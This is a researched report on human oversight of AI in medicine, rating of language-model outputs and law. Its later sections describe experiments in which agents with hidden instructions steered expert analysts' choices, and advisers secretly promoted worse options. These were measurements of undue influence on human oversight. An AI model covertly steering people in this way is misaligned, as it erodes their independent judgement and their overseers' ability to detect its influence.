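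A hospital could still record the answers its clinicians give before seeing the advice and count how often they disagree with the tool across thousands of cases. This would reveal a sudden rise in disagreement even if no individual clinician had noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

### Losing the skill to check

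All of these reviewers had learned to do the task without the machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gradually removes this advantage. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch it and take over when it fails. People lose skills they don't use, and an operator who only watches gets little practice, yet must take over in the abnormal situations that demand the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

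The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Sánchez describes, examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI to point out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

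Bainbridge's argument predicts this, but the study was not randomised. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have searched less carefully because they were used to a machine searching with them, and that habit could be quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

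Even if the AI caused the whole fall, a hospital using it could still detect adenomas in more patients overall. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reports, similar systems raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If the AI raises that share by 9 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, overall detection will rise as long as doctors use it in more than 40% of colonoscopies. The patients worse off are those whose doctor has become used to the AI and has to work without it.

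Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. In *Chest auscultation*, an essay published that September, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) propose that doctors protect their skill with a stethoscope by comparing what they hear with the AI's interpretation. That would give doctors some of the practice Bainbridge thought supervisors needed, though nobody appears to have tested whether it works.

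## Breast screening with the work divided between machine and reader

A hospital can use AI to decide how much human attention each scan gets, instead of asking a radiologist to weigh the AI's answer against her own. The chest X-ray researchers could only calculate what a division of cases might achieve, but breast-screening programmes have tried one. In a large Swedish trial, a radiologist read every scan, and the AI's score determined whether a second radiologist read it too.

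### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). They can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for roughly every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of the breast radiologists needed to do these readings.

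A risk score can show where a second reading is most likely to find something. In the Swedish trial, called MASAI, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lång and colleagues report what screening found among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers detected | Women screened per cancer |
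|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If a second reading finds one more cancer for every ten already detected in a group, second readings would find about 21 more cancers among the 2,875 women with a score of 10 and about 4 more among the other 36,815. The table may exaggerate the contrast, because the scans with lower scores had only one reader, who knew the score.

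### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that outcome. The number of interval cancers given below comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the other counts come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

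| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

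The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues point out that the AI group did not have more low-grade in situ cancers (cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

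Overdiagnosis would also inflate the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If none of the 76 extra cancers would ever have caused harm, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 76% (262 of 344). Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were dangerous, because catching dangerous cancers earlier ought to leave fewer advanced ones to find.

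### A larger study without randomisation

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each chose whether to use viewing software with AI for that scan. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of them used it.

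The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal and applied a "safety net" to the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious scans clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to look again. Radiologists saw such alerts on 2,233 scans and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed those cancers, though the other reader might have caught some.

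Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups of scans differed. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the comparison group had a larger share of suspicious scans. To correct for this, the researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read a scan and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They gave most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

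| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment changed the recall comparison even more, from 16% more recalls with AI to slightly fewer. The adjustment treats all scans without the normal tag alike, so some bias remains if radiologists moved the most suspicious of these to their usual software. That would make both the recall rate and the detection rate in the AI group look too low.

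To check for bias, the researchers ran the same analysis on a placebo that should have had no effect. The difference was only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so a moderate bias is still possible. PRAIM supports MASAI's finding that screening with AI detects more cancers, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the gain. In situ cancers also made up more than half of the adjusted increase, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern than in MASAI.

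### Why dividing the work might help

In most of the earlier experiments, people had to decide how far to trust each recommendation, and many did this badly. In MASAI, the AI's score determined which scans got a second reader, so radiologists did not have to make that decision. Second readings went to the scans where another opinion was most likely to matter. A scoring mistake was not necessarily serious, because one radiologist still looked for cancer in the scans that the AI scored too low.

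In both studies, the radiologist also read the scan before the AI pointed out any suspicious area. In MASAI, she turned on the AI's marks only after reading the scan, and in PRAIM, the alert appeared only if she had judged a scan clear that the AI had classified as suspicious. Committing to an answer first did not help the clinicians who listened to heart sounds, but they could only replay the recording, whereas a radiologist can re-examine the particular spot the AI marked.

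But the work was not fully divided, because MASAI's radiologists could see the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues chose this deliberately, expecting readers who knew how common cancer was at each score to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. In effect, the score supplied the base rate that people tend to neglect. But the score comes from the same image the radiologist is reading, so she may count the same evidence twice, as the chest radiologists seem to have done.

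MASAI compared double reading with a system in which AI both chose the number of readers and showed them its marks. It shows that a programme can drop most second readings and still detect at least as many cancers, but not which part of the system produced the increase. Removing second readings cannot reveal more cancers, so the increase probably came from what the AI showed the radiologists, or from their reading more carefully when they knew that nobody else would look. MASAI is therefore at least as much evidence for assisting radiologists as for dividing the work. To separate the possible causes of the increase, a trial would need one group in which the AI chose the number of readers but showed them nothing, and another in which two readers saw its marks on every scan.

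MASAI also does not show how well radiologists overrode the AI. The researchers told them to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% for risk, except for obvious false positives, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of this group. Hernström and colleagues take this as a reason to leave the final decision with radiologists. The overrides certainly prevented many false alarms, but judging them requires knowing how many of the women who were not recalled turned out to have cancer. The same is true of the 1,156 alerts that PRAIM's radiologists rejected.

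In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read the scans, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI gave a detection rate 4% higher than double reading, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% higher. The gain was smaller than MASAI's, which fits the idea that seeing the AI's output helped MASAI's readers. But the studies used different software and procedures, and the review advises against pooling their results because they were designed to answer different questions.

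### Separate roles for AI and radiologist

Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team helped run the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for dividing the work on principle. Their editorial appeared in the journal *Radiology* in July 2025. As RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) explains, they propose three arrangements:

- The AI works first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
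- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- A rule allocates each case to the AI, to a radiologist or to both.

Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that the leaders favour dividing cases between AI and radiologists. This could mean letting the AI clear normal scans by itself, or using its risk score to set the number of readers, as MASAI did. Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's data to estimate the effect of the first option. They calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection with AI would still have been 16.7% higher than without it, and recalls 15% lower. However, the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 normal-tagged scans in the AI group would have been missed. No programme tested this approach, and radiologists who read only the remaining scans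 might read them differently.

Having the AI and the radiologist work in sequence does not remove the need for review. A radiologist who relies on an AI's summary of the records has to notice if it left out an earlier cancer, and people are bad at catching that kind of omission. If the AI drafts the report afterwards, somebody has to check the draft. Rajpurkar and Topol accept that AI needs to get much better at handling patients' records before the first arrangement can spread. They expect the boundaries between the arrangements to "often blur", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

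Many radiologists object to letting AI decide any case alone. In interviews for *From resistance to reliance*, 15 of 18 radiologists stressed human control and oversight, and several warned against sending unreviewed AI results to patients or their doctors. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) calls a radiologist's final supervision indispensable, partly because of legal liability. *Radiologist burnout* adds that AI struggles with rare lesions, unusual patterns and poor-quality images. These weaknesses matter more when no person looks at the scan, but a MASAI-style rule largely avoids that problem because a radiologist still reads every scan.

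If AI takes the routine scans, junior radiologists lose the practice they need to learn what normal looks like, and they will eventually have to read the hard cases. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes, and for a certification process for clinical AI. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a2z Radiology AI.

### Learning when to defer

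MASAI gave second readings to the scans most likely to show cancer, but those are not always the scans where another reader helps most. An obvious tumour, for example, gets a high score even though almost any radiologist would see it. Learning to defer trains a model to predict, for each case, whether a person would do better than the model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the learning-to-defer problem.

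Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all errors are equally bad and the person's time is free, the best rule is to defer when

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

where x is everything the model can see about the case. If the person's time has a cost, her advantage must be at least as large as that cost, measured in errors.

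An invented example shows why the rule needs both probabilities:

| Kind of scan | Share of scans | Model right | Radiologist right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 60% | 98% | 95% | Model |
| Scar from surgery | 25% | 80% | 90% | Radiologist |
| Very dense tissue | 15% | 70% | 60% | Model |

The model alone is right 89.3% of the time and the radiologist alone 88.5%. Following the rule, which gives her the scans with scars, raises accuracy to 91.8%. A simpler system that deferred to her whenever the model was less than 85% sure would reach only 90.3%, because it would also give her the scans of dense tissue, where she is even less reliable than the model. If her time on each scan counts as 0.05 of an error, she should still read the scans with scars, but at 0.15 the model should decide everything.

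Mozannar and Sontag train a model to make predictions and to defer to an expert at the same time. A simple model trained to handle every kind of case may do none of them well. If it can defer one kind to an expert who is already good at it, training can focus on the others, even if that makes the model worse on the cases it defers.

The method needs records that include the case, the right answer and the person's decision. These are scarce, and in fields such as bail the selective labels problem leaves many right answers unknown. The person may also have contextual information, such as what the patient told her, and the model then has to learn from her past record when that information tends to help.

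A reader's past accuracy must also hold for the cases deferred to her. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) found that its rule deferred a larger share of malignant cases than of other cases, so reviewers would see a different mix of cases than in ordinary practice. It also notes that the final accuracy would depend on who read the deferred cases and what further imaging they had. A hospital that trained its rule on specialists' readings and then sent the cases to trainees could defer too often.

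*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the method on the readings from the chest X-ray experiment. Choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist gave an accuracy of 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, raised accuracy to 97.5%. Always using that third option gave 92.3%.

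The improvement may not depend on deciding case by case when to defer. A version that used only the condition in question, one of 14, and nothing about the individual X-ray also reached 97.5%, so a fixed list of who handles which condition could explain the gain. Sun and colleagues also had to treat the pooled answers of up to ten radiologists as those of one reader, because no single radiologist had read enough of the X-rays. They found similar gains on two larger collections of X-rays, but there they simulated both the AI's answers and those of the radiologists who saw its guidance.

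## People reviewing the work of language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce answers, plans and whole analyses, which take longer to check than the score or marked spot on a scan that a radiologist gets from an AI. Developers ask people to rate models' answers and then train models on the ratings, so a mistake that raters miss can pass into the next model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured paid raters' ability to judge such material, with and without a model's help.

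### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

The researchers recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements about 3,957 items with known answers. In some items, raters decided whether a household robot should refuse a task as unsafe, or whether a chatbot's final message was deceptive. Others covered cultural knowledge, facts that anyone can look up, puzzles, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Committees were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time. They often made different mistakes:

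| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the committees would be wrong only when both were wrong, and would score 78.0%. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the committees' would correct 37% of its errors but make 24% of its right answers wrong, lowering the score by 2.8 points.

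Committees complemented Sonnet better than a second model did, because they shared fewer of its errors. On the 3,163 items that the researchers kept for testing, always picking the better of Sonnet's and a committee's answers would have scored 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Committees were also better at refusing unsafe household tasks when the objects and actions were clearly specified. They correctly refused 48 such tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that committees accepted.

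But the perfect chooser's score includes luck. On the test items about chatbot replies, committees scored 46% and Sonnet 53%, both close to chance, while a perfect chooser would have scored 70%. If two people guessed by tossing coins, each would be right half the time, and a perfect chooser between them would score 75%, even though nobody could learn when to prefer one coin to the other. Part of the 12.7% was therefore probably unachievable by any real method.

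### Help that made people repeat the model's errors

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of helping raters. In one, Sonnet wrote up to three likely answers with a short reason for each, and the rater chose the final answer. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence levels, to discourage raters from deferring to its top answer.

In the other, Gemini split the item into smaller questions and answered each one several times. If its answers to a question mostly agreed, it filled in the result as a suggestion the rater could edit. Otherwise it left the question to her. Gemini then broke the unresolved questions down further or combined the answers into a final response for her to review.

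The table compares the committees with the model that helped them. The third column is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Help given to the committee | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
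| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

On items the model got wrong, committees were right far less often with either kind of help than without it. Gemini's help still raised their overall accuracy by two points, because they gained more on the items Gemini got right than they lost on the items it got wrong. With Gemini's help, they were also about a point more accurate than Gemini alone. This small complementarity came mainly from the questions on cultural knowledge.

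That improvement reduced the potential gain from combining the committees' answers with Gemini's. A perfect method of choosing between Gemini's answer and an unaided committee's would have scored 76.6%. With aided committees it would have scored only about 71%, because they corrected fewer of Gemini's errors. The help also changed which errors people made. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

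Raters still followed Sonnet's ranking when it was hidden from them. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions and 16% on the chatbot replies. The answers were in random order, so the written reasons probably steered the raters.

In one item, a user asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones. The two candidate replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had apparently mentioned earlier. The user preferred that reply, as did all three unaided raters. Sonnet favoured the other, on the grounds that the questions about the film seemed "out of place without prior context". All three raters who saw Sonnet's reasons made the same choice as Sonnet. They could not see the earlier conversation, so they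 could not easily tell that the objection was mistaken.

Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts of a task to the rater. But on the cultural questions, it answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so raters were mostly approving its answers.

The researchers collected the aided and unaided judgements in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. All the unaided judgements about household robots came from just 11 people. Weaker raters in the aided groups would not easily explain the main result, though. Aided raters did better than unaided raters where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, whereas weaker raters should have done worse on every kind of item.

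On the look-up questions, Sonnet could search the web when producing the answers that the researchers scored, but not when helping raters. Its help lowered committees' accuracy on these questions by 26.3 points. Shi and colleagues suggest giving raters evidence instead of advice. They cite work by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on a model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

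### Items chosen because models find them hard

Shi and colleagues kept only sets of questions on which a test model scored below 70%, since people can correct almost nothing when a model is nearly perfect. They rejected two sets because models already scored about 96% on them. Committees could correct Sonnet on 12.7% of items, but given how the questions were selected, that figure does not predict how often people could correct a model in ordinary work.

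This selection also makes Sonnet's suggestions look less useful than they might be elsewhere. The suggestions raised committees' accuracy by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and lowered it by 16.1 points where it was wrong. At those rates, suggestions improve overall accuracy if the model is right on more than about 69% of items. With a model that is right 95% of the time, aided committees would be about 6 points more accurate than unaided ones.

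Reviewers would still be right only about 80% of the time, because they would miss 16% of the items the model got right. The model alone would do far better, though people would probably find such items easier too, which would narrow the gap.

### Choosing between answers by confidence

If help from a model makes people repeat its mistakes, an organisation could collect the person's and the model's answers separately and choose between them afterwards. Confidence-based routing chooses by how confident each seems. Researchers can ask the model for its confidence, or ask it the same question five times and count how often its answers agree. The simplest rule takes the more confident answer. Another uses the person's answer whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and a third uses both confidences to predict how likely each answer is to be right.

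Shi and colleagues tried these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. Even with whichever rule did best on the test items, the result averaged 0.3 points worse than always using the better source. Over the whole test set, the simplest rule did slightly better, raising accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9% when the committees were unaided. Choosing perfectly on every item would have raised it by 12.1 points.

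The accuracy of any such rule is

a + (corrections it selects) − (spoilings it selects)

where a is the model's accuracy and the other two terms are shares of all items. To gain much, the rule has to find the items on which people are right and the model is wrong, while avoiding the reverse. One version of the third rule sent 83 more items to the committees than the simplest rule did. It corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors and introduced 16 new ones. With Gemini, the third rule always chose the model and missed all 418 possible corrections.

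Confidence was a weak guide partly because it did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. On the AUC measure used for the radiologists, where guessing scores 0.5, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. Better calibration does not necessarily help, because a model that is right on 65% of items and reports 65% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet reviewers cannot use its confidence to choose which answers to replace.

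Models can also be consistently wrong. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the committee was right. The simplest rule broke ties in the model's favour, so even a unanimous committee could not overturn those answers.

A model's uncertainty does not mean that people will do better. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and a committee disagreed with Sonnet, the committee was right more often on cultural knowledge (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on puzzles (17 to 11). The same puzzles can confuse both, and people can agree on a wrong answer. In several cases, the rule rejected a correct answer from an inconsistent model because two raters had answered "unknown" to every part of a puzzle.

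These differences suggest routing questions by subject instead. The researchers gave another model, GPT-5.4-mini, written rules about which questions suit people, but its choices were on average about a point less accurate than the model's own answers. GPT-5.4-mini also applied the rules inconsistently. When the researchers added examples to its instructions, it reassigned 20 of 54 puzzles, because it classed them as mechanical work under one set of instructions and as formal reasoning under the other.

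Those rules came from an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026). Its model, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the 952 test items, and committees were right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Routing by confidence gained 0.4 points, too little for a study of that size to distinguish from chance.

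Xu and colleagues also showed raters the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on items the model got right. On items the model got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Unlike Sonnet's help in the later study, this help did not reduce corrections, possibly because unaided raters had fewer to lose. They were right on only about 19% of the items the model got wrong.

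In the May study, dividing items into smaller questions produced no correct answers on the 17 deception items. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the questions GPT-5-mini generated covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. In the later study, the model had to explain how each smaller question served the overall task. Aided committees scored 48% on one set of deception questions, about the same as the 47% they scored unaided.

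### Analysts whose agent had a hidden preference

All of these items had a right, or at least an agreed, answer. Professional work also involves choices between options that a competent person could defend. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far an AI agent influences such choices. The trial came from Anthropic, which makes the agent.

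Fifty specialists in estimating cause and effect analysed data with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend either extending the programme to all farms or ending it. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the five choices that the analysts faced:

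| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method | Compare farms' levels, with adjustments | Compare their changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Farms in the programme |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Extend it |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

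On the first four choices, analysts took the favoured option 86% of the time. This does not mean that the agent decided 86% of the choices, because a coin would match an analyst's own preference half the time anyway. Suppose the agent settled a share m of the choices and had no effect on the rest. Then

0.86 = m + (1 − m)/2

which makes m equal to 0.72. The trial's direct estimate is also 72 percentage points: analysts were that much more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

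Analysts who had already taken a side had limited protection from the agent's influence. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against their side than if it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but the p-value was 0.069, so the difference could be due to chance. The agent may also have influenced recommendations indirectly, since the choice of measure and method can determine whether the estimated gain reaches the board's target. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, a difference of only about ten of the 50 analysts.

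When asked to justify their choices, 77% of analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who didn't mention the agent may still have known that it influenced them, because people asked to justify a statistical method usually give reasons rather than say who suggested it. But a manager reading their explanations would not learn how much the agent had contributed. Turner argues that asking people how much they relied on AI also gives an incomplete picture.

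The trial tested an agent that was instructed to take a side. An agent without such instructions might have weaker preferences or describe both options, so 72 points is not an estimate of how much agents sway analysts in everyday work. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was low-stakes and fairly neutral in its values, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but the main effect is too large for this to be a serious concern.

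IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Expertise seemed to matter more in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), which observed 20 professionals doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so they could check the agent's work. The two findings are compatible, since knowing enough to spot an invalid method does not help an analyst choose between two valid ones.

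### Persuasion or deference

The agent's recommendations in the Anthropic trial were neither right nor wrong, so counting corrections and spoilings cannot show whether the analysts did anything wrong. Always following the agent and always overriding it would both have been defensible. Herdagdelen and colleagues note that research on over-reliance usually assumes that decisions have a correct answer.

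The analysts arguably behaved reasonably, since they accepted an honest argument for a sound option. An analyst who considers two methods equally good loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion, and saves time. The agent also seemed competent. According to IT之家, 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. But the coin flips did not determine who used the agent, so the people who worked without it may have differed in other ways. Competence at coding is also weak evidence of good judgement about which farms to count.

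The opposing argument begins with the fact that the same analysts could easily have made the opposite choice. A trusted colleague's preference is usually evidence that an option is better, because she would have preferred the other option if it had been better. A coin flip determined the agent's preference, so that preference was not evidence for either option, although the agent's arguments might still have been good. The analysts did not know about the coin flip, and it may have been reasonable for them to give the preference some weight. But to judge which option is better, an analyst needs to compare a good argument for one with the best argument for the other.

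People also can't necessarily tell whether the advice they receive is good. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants, in which some AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called one such adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of another that also used established influence tactics. The researchers had designed one option to be best, so following the advice was clearly a mistake. In the farm trial, the same willingness to follow advice would not produce errors that could be counted.

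Even if each analyst's choice is defensible, when many analysts use the same agent, the noise between them, which would partly cancel out, may become a shared bias. Suppose the choice of method moves an estimate 2 points above or below the midpoint between two defensible answers. If ten analysts choose independently and at random, their average will have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points around the midpoint. If they all follow an agent that always picks the same method, their average will be 2 points off, and their agreement will make it look more reliable than it is. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a similar "false consensus".

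An experiment could help separate persuasion from deference by adapting MacCrimmon's study of executives, who heard arguments for and against the principles they had violated. Before submitting their reports, analysts would read the best case for the option they had rejected. Those who switched again might simply be agreeing with the latest argument, while those who kept their choice would have a reason for it that held up against the opposing case.

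According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest arguments for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first looks less promising on its own, because many analysts abandoned a view they already held.

An organisation can also check whether the disputed choices matter. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions would change under alternative choices. In the farm task, the four analytical choices allow 16 combinations, and a coding agent could run all of them. If every combination supported the same recommendation, it would make little difference whether the analyst or the agent had chosen among them. If the recommendation varied, the board could see which choices it depended on and make those choices itself.

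## Laws that require human review

Some laws require a human reviewer or restrict decisions made without one. The main European examples are the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK's version of the GDPR.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for recruitment and credit scoring as well as AI in some medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

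- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- override it or decide not to use it
- halt it with a "stop" button or something similar

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

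Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, although a lender that wanted to check its overrides would need to keep them until it knew which borrowers had repaid.

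The Act makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness may not be enough, since teaching students about the bias only partly helped in the flight simulator. Article 14 also omits automation neglect, and an overseer trained only to avoid over-reliance might wrongly override more correct recommendations. The article sets no minimum correction rate or other measure of effective oversight.

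These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a company could keep using a recruitment tool released in November 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

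### Rights that depend on having no reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where a contract makes the automated decision necessary. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

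The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Under *Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the UK GDPR, organisations can automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, requires organisations to tell people about these decisions, provide human intervention on request, and let people make representations and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

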